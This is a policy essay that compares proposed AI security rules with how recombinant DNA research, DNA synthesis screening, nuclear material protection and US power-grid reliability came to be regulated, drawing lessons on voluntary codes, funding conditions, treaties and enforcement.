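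In 1976, the guidelines let a researcher cut up all the DNA from a monkey's liver and insert the pieces at random into K-12, using either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain. The researcher could therefore work in a less secure laboratory by using a weaker bacterium. Both options were strict because monkeys are close relatives of humans, so a virus hidden in their DNA might infect people. The same experiment on DNA from a harmless plant generally needed only P2 and EK1.

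The choice was limited in practice because no EK3 strain existed yet and few institutions had a P4 laboratory. Most researchers had to pick different DNA or wait. RAND's SL5 also sets a requirement that nobody could meet when RAND described it. A regulator can reasonably set such a level, as long as everyone understands that it will stop the work for a while.

AI has no good equivalent of the EK scale, which graded biological containment. An EK2 bacterium that escapes is still weakened, and someone who comes across it can't easily undo that. A stolen or downloaded model may carry safety training, but whoever holds the weights can remove it cheaply. Until developers find safeguards that still work after a model is stolen, an AI regulator can use only something like the P scale, which graded physical containment.

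### Ten litres, and the world outside the laboratory

The 1978 version of the guidelines required the NIH director's approval for certain experiments that used more than ten litres of culture. A larger culture holds more bacteria, so more are likely to survive if it escapes. Suppose each millilitre holds a billion bacteria and one in a hundred million could survive outside the lab. About 100 would survive if a ten-millilitre flask went down the drain, and about 100,000 if ten litres did.

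Volume was a crude measure of danger, because a large tank can hold harmless bacteria, but an inspector could read the volume off the tank. Regulators use the amount of computing that goes into an AI model for much the same reason, and it too is only a crude measure of danger.

Drug companies soon needed cultures larger than ten litres. They voluntarily submitted plans to make human insulin, growth hormone and other proteins, and NIH approved them after the RAC studied each one. In April 1980 NIH published containment recommendations for large-scale work. The ten-litre limit, which had nearly barred larger work, was now the point above which extra rules applied. *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels*, from NIH's 2002 guidelines, still has separate provisions for cultures above ten litres.

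The 1976 guidelines prohibited the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. Researchers could not get permission for a field trial by using a better laboratory, because a laboratory cannot contain an organism that has been released. NIH later allowed exceptions, and in 1983 it approved a trial of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. A federal judge blocked it the next year because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects.

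The guidelines treated how securely to keep an organism and whether to release it as separate questions, much as an AI regulator would set a model's security level separately from its degree of deployment. They allowed most laboratory work at the right containment level, but prohibited any release without an exception. AI companies, by contrast, have mostly released their models unless they found a reason to hold them back.

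### Who had to follow the guidelines

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) limits the guidelines to NIH-supported research. For a university, the guidelines were close to law, because breaking them could cost it funding. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, the other two main funders of this research. Each university had a biosafety committee to oversee the work, and some experiments also needed NIH approval.

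The condition still relied on researchers to report honestly. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and members of the university later had to explain the episode at a Senate hearing. The rule changed what the scientists did, but nobody from NIH was in the laboratory, and a less scrupulous group might have kept the clones and said nothing.

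Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines. From January 1980 they could comply voluntarily. A company could register its experiments, ask NIH to certify a new strain, and have NIH check that its biosafety committee met the requirements. NIH also set out how it would protect trade secrets. Few companies would have sent it anything without that protection. Talbot counted 51 companies that had registered their committees by 1983, which is a respectable number, but he doesn't say how many had not.

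Some local and state governments made the NIH guidelines compulsory. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board investigated. The board's members included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, an engineer and a social worker, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 allowing the research under the guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council made these terms binding in February. Five other towns and cities made the guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland.

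### Why Congress passed nothing

In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to ensure that everyone followed the guidelines, not only grant recipients. A committee of federal agencies recommended a law in 1977. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, and more than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees. None of the bills reached the floor of either chamber. Another attempt failed in 1978.

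Talbot blames the bills' failure on great disagreement over their provisions. The disputes included whether a federal law should override stricter local ones, such as Cambridge's, and who should do the regulating. Many scientists also lobbied against the bills, fearing that a statute would lock in rules they expected to be relaxed. The case for urgency then weakened in June 1977, when a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, produced a consensus among experts that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

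Congress's failure to pass a law is hard to regret much, because it might have written the 1976 levels into a statute just before NIH decided that many of them were too high. But legislators did not know this when they started, and they could have required companies to follow NIH's current guidelines without writing the levels into the law. Without a law, the country would have had no way to compel a private laboratory to act if the Falmouth experts had reached the opposite conclusion.

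Britain had less trouble regulating genetic manipulation because ministers could use a 1974 act that already covered workplaces in general, so they didn't need a new law about genetics. From August 1978, regulations required anyone planning such work, whether in a company or a university, to notify both the workplace safety regulator (the Health and Safety Executive) and the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which gave advice on containment. Notification is a light requirement, but it gave officials a list of who was doing the work, which the US government never had for companies.

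### How NIH relaxed the limits

NIH consulted widely before relaxing its guidelines. The RAC drafted changes, published them for comment, and held more meetings on viruses and plant diseases. In July 1978 NIH published a new 136-page proposal, which explained which suggestions it had rejected and why. It mailed the proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses, and held a public hearing. The revised guidelines, published that December, lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones.

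The guidelines also included a procedure for changing them again. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH published at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee debated and voted in public, and an official made the final decision. After that, NIH revised the guidelines roughly every three months, mostly to lower the required containment, with evidence from experiments it had funded to measure the risks.

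The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) wrote the rules, but outsiders could read each proposal in advance and a named official was responsible for the result. This is a fairly good answer to the worry that a committee revising a technical standard will end up writing the law unseen. The RAC's task was easier because most of the work used one organism, E. coli K-12. The strain was the same in 1982 as in 1976, so evidence about it accumulated. AI developers replace their models every few months, and they can infer much less about a new model from a test that the previous one passed.

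In 1983, Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard. He was an NIH official defending NIH's record, and an absence of known accidents is weaker evidence than a direct test. But the experts at Falmouth also had direct evidence about K-12. None of this evidence showed that working with dangerous pathogens was safe, and NIH continued to require prior review for some experiments.

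### What Asilomar left out

Critics have long complained that scientists at Asilomar settled among themselves a matter that concerned everyone, and that they set aside deliberate misuse. *A Controversy On Tape* describes a debate confined to a small circle of scientists until those at the 1973 conference decided to make it public. Berg later replied that they had only three days and needed to spend them on the immediate question of accidents. The participants expected to deal with the other questions as they became more pressing.

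This is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but it doesn't explain why non-scientists had so small a part in deciding how much risk was acceptable. NIH was slow to give them a larger one. The RAC began with 14 members, all scientists, and added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. From 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or public health, and each local biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution. The Cambridge board's members studied the guidelines for months and then mostly endorsed them, which suggests that scientists had less to fear from the public than many of them thought.

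Misuse was a more serious omission. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into force a month after Asilomar, but it gave no one a way to check what a private person ordered for a laboratory. The P and EK levels protect the public from a careful researcher's accident, but someone trying to make a weapon would ignore them.

### Screening orders for DNA

Misuse became a practical problem once companies began selling DNA made to order. A customer sends a gene-synthesis company a sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and posts it. In 2002, scientists in New York State reported making live poliovirus from sequence data and short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. Companies can guard against misuse by comparing each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. When they find a match, they check who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

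*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how screening began as a private effort. A few companies screened orders in the early 2000s, but many did not. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter invented a company and had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The fragment was nearly useless as a weapon, since it contained only 78 of the virus's roughly 185,000 units, but the delivery was a very effective warning to the industry.

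Companies had also seen Congress pass a hasty law in 2004, which made synthesising the smallpox virus without authorisation a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus to include anything with more than 85 per cent of the same gene sequence, which arguably covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. A supplier could therefore have helped to commit a felony by filling an ordinary order. Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to argue for better rules, but it relied on volunteers and faded away.

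Gene synthesis companies nearly competed to have the weakest screening standard. In 2009 one group of companies was finishing a code that required human experts to examine suspicious matches, when two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper system that only compared orders automatically with a fixed list. Critics thought this was worse than what many companies already did, and the two manufacturers withdrew it within months. In November 2009 they joined three others in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which published a common protocol. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, members check orders against a shared database of regulated pathogens and supply genes from those pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.

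The US government followed in 2010 with voluntary screening guidance, which *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls the first from any national government. Officials had argued that guidance would be easier to update than a statute and would not need a new regulatory apparatus. Karnofsky's main argument for starting with voluntary AI rules is the same. The government took 13 years to revise the guidance, whereas NIH had revised its guidelines every three months when they were compulsory for anyone with a grant. NIH probably revised faster because it had a standing committee and a procedure for making changes, while nobody had a comparable duty to keep the screening guidance current.

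### From guidance to a funding condition, twice

In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and asked the government to fund only researchers who bought from compliant suppliers. The government did not adopt that condition until April 2024. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers to federally funded researchers would screen sequences of 200 units or more from 26 April 2025. From 13 October 2026 the threshold would fall to 50, and suppliers would also have to look for short pieces that a customer could assemble into something dangerous.

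The second stage never took effect. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took about 18 months. During that time, most major suppliers kept screening voluntarily, but researchers and small suppliers could not be sure what the government would require.

The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026 and will be fully in force by October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the changes. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 units or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and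 keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the software and the suppliers' checks by trying to get past them, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to confirm their own compliance.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. These are the closest biological equivalent to downloadable AI weights, because the supplier never sees what the customer prints later. Under the new rules, a machine must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But this requirement applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries about the many older machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it.

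A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to police their staff, but it does not affect laboratories that never applied for a grant. An estimated 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom 王 also quotes, points out that someone could also get around the rules by ordering many pieces shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and joining them.

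Those responsible for the checks may also lack money. NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding and that a later administration can revise the whole policy. Events in 2025 made this a practical concern.

Unusually, many suppliers want a law. Gammack, who heads one of them, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a competitor that skips it may win the customer. This is Alder's complaint about Birch, except that the supplier in Alder's position is asking for a law that covers both companies. Large companies can also gain from rules that small ones struggle to afford, so Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn of regulatory capture in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They suggest public standards and a market in outside screening services, so that a small supplier doesn't have to build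 its own system.

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis suppliers to carry out screening, whoever their customers are. That June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, DNA manufacturers and Nobel laureates signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI is a think tank that helped organise the letter. By mid-November Congress had not passed the bill or its House counterpart.

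A US law would affect some foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, so a foreign company that refused to screen would lose a large market. The funding condition gives foreign suppliers a weaker incentive to screen, since it covers only part of what Americans buy. Some of the biggest Chinese suppliers already belong to the IGSC, although China has no national rules on screening.

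Britain's system was more compulsory than the American one in 1978 but is now weaker. Suppliers and customers can ignore the screening guidance it published in October 2024 without penalty. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require every business making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Member states would carry out audits, and fines could reach 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. The law would cover sales to private laboratories, which the American policy leaves out. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

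## Nuclear material: recommended protection levels that states wrote into law

In September 1975 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, published recommendations on guarding nuclear material. They had no legal force, but within three years exporting countries were making them a condition of sale, and parts of them later entered a treaty and national law. Countries that wanted nuclear fuel had to follow the recommendations because they had few other places to buy it, whereas the American guidelines on recombinant DNA bound laboratories that wanted government grants.

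The document, still known by its reference number, INFCIRC/225, is mostly about plutonium and enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to under 5 per cent for most power stations and to around 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical plant can extract it. Both routes need large and expensive plants. Stealing the material avoids the need to build them, much as stealing model weights avoids the cost of training a model.

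### Three categories

INFCIRC/225 sorts material into three categories by type and quantity, with Category I the most dangerous. The table lists the thresholds for fresh material in *Appendix M to Part 110*, part of the export rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
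| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Suppose a supplier sends a research reactor 6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Only the 5.4 kilograms of uranium-235 count, so the shipment is Category I. If the supplier split it into two equal shipments, each would be Category II, but if the reactor stored them together, the combined material would be Category I. If the uranium were enriched to only 19 per cent, the same 6 kilograms would contain 1.14 kilograms of uranium-235 and fall into Category III. An operator can therefore cut its security costs by switching to a less dangerous fuel.

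The annex to a later convention sets the minimum protection for each category during international transport, and NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* copies those requirements word for word into American rules. Category III material stored along the way must be in an area with controlled access. For Category II, the storage area must be under constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices and have a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I, the operator must also admit only people it has established are trustworthy, and the guards must be in close contact with a response force.

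Before transport, the sender, carrier and receiver of Category II or III material must agree when, where and how responsibility will pass between them. The 5.4-kilogram consignment would also need escorts who watch it constantly and can call the response force. INFCIRC/225 itself is far more detailed and covers material that never leaves the country.

### Choosing the attacker

The category reflects how much a thief would gain, without accounting for how capable the thief is. The fourth revision of the nuclear recommendations, completed in 1999, introduced the design basis threat, a description of the attackers a facility must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, equipment and any help from insiders. The government normally defines this threat, and the operator designs its defences to match. RAND's security levels for AI similarly start from the attacker.

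In an invented example, a government tells a plant to prepare for six armed attackers with one accomplice on the staff. The attackers need twelve minutes to get into the vault after setting off the alarm, and the guards arrive in eight, so the design should stop them unless the accomplice can turn off the alarm. Mock attacks are a good way to find such weaknesses. Everton, Bayer and Carlson (2010), in *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, note that the draft fifth revision was the first to mention them explicitly, for Category I material.

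Three staff members of Australia's nuclear safeguards office also describe how a change in the expected attacker can raise the protection that the same material needs. Since 1977 states had been able to move highly radioactive material, such as spent fuel, down one protection category, because the radiation would injure anyone who tried to carry it off. The fifth revision advised states to think carefully about this reduction if they expected attackers willing to die. A store of spent fuel might then need better fences and more guards.

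An AI regulator that used RAND's scale would still need an agreed table of the security level each model requires. Such a table was easier to write for nuclear material because experts could define the categories in kilograms.

### How exporters made the advice binding

Government experts began drafting the recommendations in 1971, and some states soon used them to write their own regulations. The recommendations also began to appear in agreements that put exported material under IAEA safeguards, the checks that a buyer is not making weapons. Morawiecki, an IAEA official, quotes several of these agreements in *The IAEA's Role in Promoting Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Facilities* (1978), and their wording varies a good deal. Brazil and West Germany agreed in 1976 only to keep the agency informed of their protective measures. In 1977 Pakistan agreed to be guided by the recommendations,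 while Canada and Spain promised to meet minimum levels that closely followed them. Some agreements from the same period left out physical protection altogether.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with the help of Canadian and American technology, and the main supplier governments then began to coordinate. On 11 January 1978, fifteen of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote to the IAEA that they would follow shared guidelines when they exported nuclear goods. Their letters appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The governments wanted to avoid competing on safeguards, because a country that asked for strict conditions would lose orders to one that didn't. Alder and Birch, the two invented AI companies, face the same problem.

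Under the guidelines, the supplier and the buyer had to agree on levels of physical protection. The guidelines were voluntary for the suppliers, who had signed no treaty and faced no penalty for ignoring them. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote that they could not yet fully apply the section on technology transfers because they lacked the necessary laws. But a buyer that signed a supply agreement had a binding obligation and could lose its fuel if it broke the agreement.

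The United States also put the condition into a statute. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act took effect on 10 March 1978, and the NRC's regulations under it followed on 19 May. Ten weeks is quick for a regulator, and having an existing technical document to refer to must have helped. A buyer's government now had to promise in writing to protect American material at least as well as INFCIRC/225 recommended. For Category I material, American officials also reviewed the country's security programme, partly through visits.

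*Physical Security Assurances for U.S. Nuclear Exports* (Shea, 1978), a memorandum by the NRC's head of international programmes, describes a disagreement over buyers' written promises to protect nuclear material. The NRC wanted the promises to cover Category I material that the United States had already delivered. The State Department objected that the act didn't require this and that buyers were sensitive about Washington raising its demands on its own. The NRC's staff suggested asking for a spoken confirmation instead.

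The United States also could not fully make the promise it was asking for. It could guarantee the standard for Category I material that other countries sent to it, but until about early 1979 no rule required American companies to meet the standard for Categories II and III. If a company refused, the government would tell the exporting country, which could then cancel the shipment. So foreign buyers were under pressure to meet the recommendations before some American companies were required to.

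This is close to what Karnofsky imagined for his International AI Agency. The IAEA had no power to enforce its security advice, and Morawiecki writes that even the safeguards agreements gave it little more than a right to information and consultation. Suppliers made following the advice a condition of doing business, and a legislature then made that condition law. But these suppliers were governments, which already controlled nuclear exports and were frightened by what India had done.

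### A treaty that stopped at the factory gate

In June 1977 the IAEA circulated an American draft of a convention that would have covered nuclear facilities, material and transport. Thirty-six states met that autumn to negotiate and agreed on much, but not on whether the treaty should apply to material inside a country's own facilities. They met again in April 1978 and still couldn't agree. According to NTI, states considered protection within their own borders a domestic matter.

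The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and came into force in 1987, but its protection levels applied mainly to international transport. The convention's definition of such transport, reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chapter S Nuclear Security BB26* (2026), runs from the material's departure from the shipper's facility to its arrival at the receiver's. Other provisions, such as those on crimes, also applied domestically. But the protection levels would cover the 5.4-kilogram consignment only while it was on the lorry and the ship, and not in the reactor's storeroom, where it might spend years.

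The convention had some effect on countries that stayed out. Under Article 4 of *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, a member may not import nuclear material from a non-member without assurances that the material will have the required protection during transport. A non-member that wanted to sell to members therefore had to meet that standard.

States did not adopt an amendment covering domestic use, storage and transport, as well as sabotage, until 8 July 2005. Everton and colleagues record that an expert group had already concluded in May 2001 that the system needed strengthening. The attacks of 11 September that year probably helped too, and NTI attributes the change to the fears of terrorism that followed them.

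Two-thirds of the convention's members then had to ratify the amendment. By May 2010, only 36 of 143 had done so. It came into force on 8 May 2016, and NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* now lists 138 parties. The United States had proposed the wider scope in 1977, nearly forty years before the amendment took effect, but did not ratify it until 2015. An AI treaty that covered the inside of companies' data centres could face the same objection about domestic affairs and a similarly long delay.

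The amendment still does not make the detailed recommendations binding. It requires each state to maintain an appropriate system of protection (World Nuclear News, *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*), which leaves a lot to national judgement. It also covers only material for peaceful purposes, not weapons stockpiles. National regulators do most of the enforcement. In the United States, the NRC can inspect a plant, fine its owner or suspend its licence, none of which the IAEA can do.

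### Advice that became hard to rewrite

INFCIRC/225 became harder to change once governments had built it into their agreements. All of Australia's agreements to supply uranium require both sides to apply it, and the United States and Canada have similar agreements. A new edition can therefore affect many countries' obligations to one another.

This became a problem during work on the fifth revision. The IAEA was arranging its security guidance in tiers, with principles at the top and practical detail in separate guides, and INFCIRC/225 would have fitted better without its detail. Everton and colleagues explain that governments needed this detail to tell whether a buyer was meeting the standard, so it stayed in. The drafters also had to find wording that a wide range of governments would accept, and the revision took five years, according to NNSA, the US nuclear security agency that led the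 work. It appeared in January 2011, more than a decade after the previous one.

Slow revision did less harm for nuclear material than it would for AI. The Category I thresholds that American diplomats sent to their embassies in 1978, 2 kilograms of plutonium and 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, are still in the NRC's table, and a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was then. A threshold for AI, such as an amount of computing, would have gone out of date several times since.

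### The utilities' own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The government licensed and inspected the plant, but American utilities decided they also needed to check one another. By early 1980 they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* reports that it had an annual budget of $11 million. INPO deals with the safe running of reactors rather than theft, and it comes as near as any industry body to showing that companies can regulate themselves.

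INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of its members run reactors at other utilities, so they can recognize a badly run control room. They watch people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards, and report privately to the plant's managers. INPO also grades the plant, and the chief executives of the other utilities learn which plants did badly. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a study based on well over a hundred interviews, Rees found that practices were appalling before the Three Mile Island accident and improved dramatically afterwards. He gives INPO much of the credit for the improvement.

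His title describes the utilities' motive. Another serious accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The utilities also shared the bill, because the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law, makes all reactor owners contribute when the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than*, a blog post hostile to the NRC, argues that the accident made the utilities notice they were insuring one another. He adds that insurance would be nearly impossible to get for a plant outside INPO. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but in practice a utility can't run a reactor without it.

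Some admirers concluded that government regulation was unnecessary. *Insuring Nuclear Safety* called for abolishing the NRC and repealing the Price-Anderson Act, so that insurers would enforce safety standards instead. But repeal would have removed the shared liability that gave each utility a financial interest in the safety of other utilities' reactors.

Rees's study also gives a reason to keep the regulator. INPO had pressed Philadelphia Electric for years over poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The company then replaced its senior managers. INPO could embarrass a utility but couldn't close a reactor, and utilities took its private warnings more seriously because the NRC could order a shutdown.

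AI companies could copy the reviews more easily than the conditions that made them work. In the 1980s most American utilities had local monopolies, so a manager from Ohio lost nothing by helping a plant in Georgia. An engineer from one AI company who inspected another's security would see a direct competitor's secrets. AI companies also have no common insurance pool, and one company may gain customers when thieves steal from another. A legislature could change this by making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of their models, though careful companies would complain, with some justification, about paying for careless ones.

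### Plutonium and model weights

The nuclear comparison is imperfect because model weights can be copied. An inventory should eventually reveal that 2 kilograms of plutonium are missing, but it would not reveal that a thief had copied a model, since the original stays where it was. Police can also end the danger from stolen plutonium by recovering it, whereas recovering a stolen model file achieves nothing if the thief has made another copy.

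People who use the analogy often reply that chips are the better counterpart to uranium. Advanced AI chips are physical objects made by very few manufacturers, so a government can count them and attach conditions to their sale. This comparison works well for controlling who trains the next frontier model, but less well for theft, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

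A cap on outgoing data arguably makes model weights more like a heavy object, because stealing them takes longer and guards have time to respond, as they would at a vault. The similarity ends once the first copy gets out. A nuclear regulator can tolerate some small losses, since 100 grams of plutonium is too little for a bomb, but a single complete theft of the weights gives the thief the whole model.

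A second objection is that governments controlled nuclear supply from the start, building the first reactors and enrichment plants and later licensing private companies to enter. With AI, private companies built the frontier models and sold access to them before most governments had anyone who could evaluate one. The usual reply is that the number of suppliers matters more than who owns them. Fifteen governments were enough to set terms for most of the nuclear trade, and a few chip makers and cloud companies might do the same for AI by refusing to serve developers whose security falls below a set level.

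That reply is plausible for the next few years. But the nuclear suppliers included both sides of the Cold War, so a buyer that the United States turned away could not count on better terms from the Soviet Union. If American cloud companies demanded SL4 and Chinese ones didn't, a developer could take its business to China. It might not even need to, because anyone can download a capable open-weight model without a supplier's permission.

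## Power grids and chemical plants: industry security codes replaced by law

American electricity companies and chemical manufacturers both wrote their own safety rules, and Congress later added a law with penalties for each industry. The electricity law has no end date and is still in force, but the chemical security law expired in July 2023, although almost every member of the House of Representatives had just voted to extend it. A government that wants to turn voluntary AI rules into lasting law can learn from the differences between the two statutes.

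### Thirty-five years of peer pressure

Power companies connect their networks so that each can draw on its neighbours when a generator fails, but these connections also let faults spread. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, the industry set up the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968 to write rules for running the shared grid. NERC could not punish companies that ignored them. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, say that the early system relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now oversees NERC.

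Peer pressure became less effective in the 1990s, when the industry opened up to competition and companies could undercut their rivals by spending less on reliability. In 1997 a NERC panel recommended making the rules compulsory, and a government task force agreed. NERC supported legislation rather than using its voluntary rules to avoid it, and its board approved the text of a bill in February 1999. Several members of Congress copied the text into their bills, but none passed, partly because of disagreements over how to divide authority between the states and the federal government.

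### The blackout of August 2003

One of NERC's main rules was that the grid must always be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator. If three lines feed a city, for example, any two should be able to carry the whole load. After a line failed, operators had up to 30 minutes to prepare for the next failure.

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, were breaking this rule without knowing it. Their monitoring computers had begun to fail at 2.14 p.m. Soon after three o'clock the company started losing high-voltage lines, three of them because it had let trees grow too close. A few minutes after four, the failure spread across the Northeast and into Canada. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout affected about 50 million people and cost the United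 States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Some places had no power for four days.

The two governments' task force listed seven violations of NERC's rules, four of them by FirstEnergy. For example, FirstEnergy's operators had failed to return the grid to a safe state after the first line went down, and had not properly warned their neighbours. The other three violations involved the organisations that coordinate the grid across regions. One of these, the Midwest Independent System Operator, was supposed to oversee FirstEnergy but lacked the authority because FirstEnergy had not signed its agreement.

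NERC's audits had not caught the problems. Auditors visited too rarely and did not check everything, and a company that failed an audit did not have to fix what the auditors found. AI companies that agree to outside audits without agreeing to act on the results would be just as free to leave problems unfixed.

The task force thought that clear, compulsory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting. Making NERC's existing standards compulsory would probably not have been enough, because they had no requirements for trimming trees. NERC and the industry knew that some of the rules were vague but had been slow to improve them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S.-Canada Task Force Presents Final Report on Blackout of August 2003* (2004) points out that the causes were strikingly similar to those of earlier blackouts. This is strong evidence against relying on companies to learn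 from one another's accidents without a regulator.

A new set of NERC standards took effect in April 2005, but NERC still expected companies to comply only "as a matter of good utility practice". Congress finally acted in the Energy Policy Act of 8 August 2005, which used NERC's wording almost unchanged. FERC chose NERC as the official standards body in July 2006, and the standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007. Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards* counts from that date. NERC's president told ElectricNet (2007) that voluntary guidelines had worked very well up to a point, "but they were not enough".

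Almost four years passed between the blackout and the first enforceable standard, even though the industry wanted a law and had already drafted one. A legislature that starts drafting only after an AI disaster should expect to take longer.

### NERC drafts and FERC approves

Under the 2005 law, NERC writes the standards. A team of industry experts drafts each one, and companies and other interested groups vote on the draft, which usually needs a two-thirds majority to pass. NERC then sends the standard to FERC, which can approve it or return it but cannot rewrite it. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, though it insists that NERC explain its reasoning. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem or change an existing one.

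FERC's first big decision, in 2007, shows how it uses these powers. NERC had submitted 107 standards. FERC approved 83 and asked for more information about the other 24. It also ordered NERC to improve 56 of the approved standards, but let them take effect in the meantime. This was sensible, since having a flawed standard that companies must follow is often better than waiting for a good one. First and Faugust count only three proposed standards that FERC has returned outright, but by March 2016 FERC had issued 819 orders for changes and other work on the standards.

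The arrangement was slow at first. NERC had said it could develop most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15, but standards took nearly two years on average. Three years after the 2007 decision, NERC had dealt with only about 15 per cent of the changes FERC had asked for. In one case, the companies' votes had held up a change indefinitely.

In March 2010 FERC ordered NERC to ensure that a vote could not block a required standard. NERC and the trade associations objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC replied that NERC had to respond to an order but could choose how. In these cases NERC's board can now accept a 60 per cent majority after a technical conference, or have NERC's management draft the standard. A law that gave AI companies a similar role should include this kind of override from the start. Otherwise the developers with the weakest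 security could vote down a cap on outgoing data indefinitely.

Six regional bodies check compliance through audits, spot checks and companies' own reports. They cover more than 1,800 companies, up from about 1,400 before FERC pushed to include more wind and solar farms. In 2025 the maximum fine was $1,584,648 per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to about $47.5 million.

Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million to settle possible violations of reliability standards after a blackout on 26 February 2008. An engineer had switched off a second layer of protection on some equipment without telling the dispatcher on duty, and neither the company's system operator nor the regional coordinator knew that any protection was off. The standards had become binding only in June 2007.

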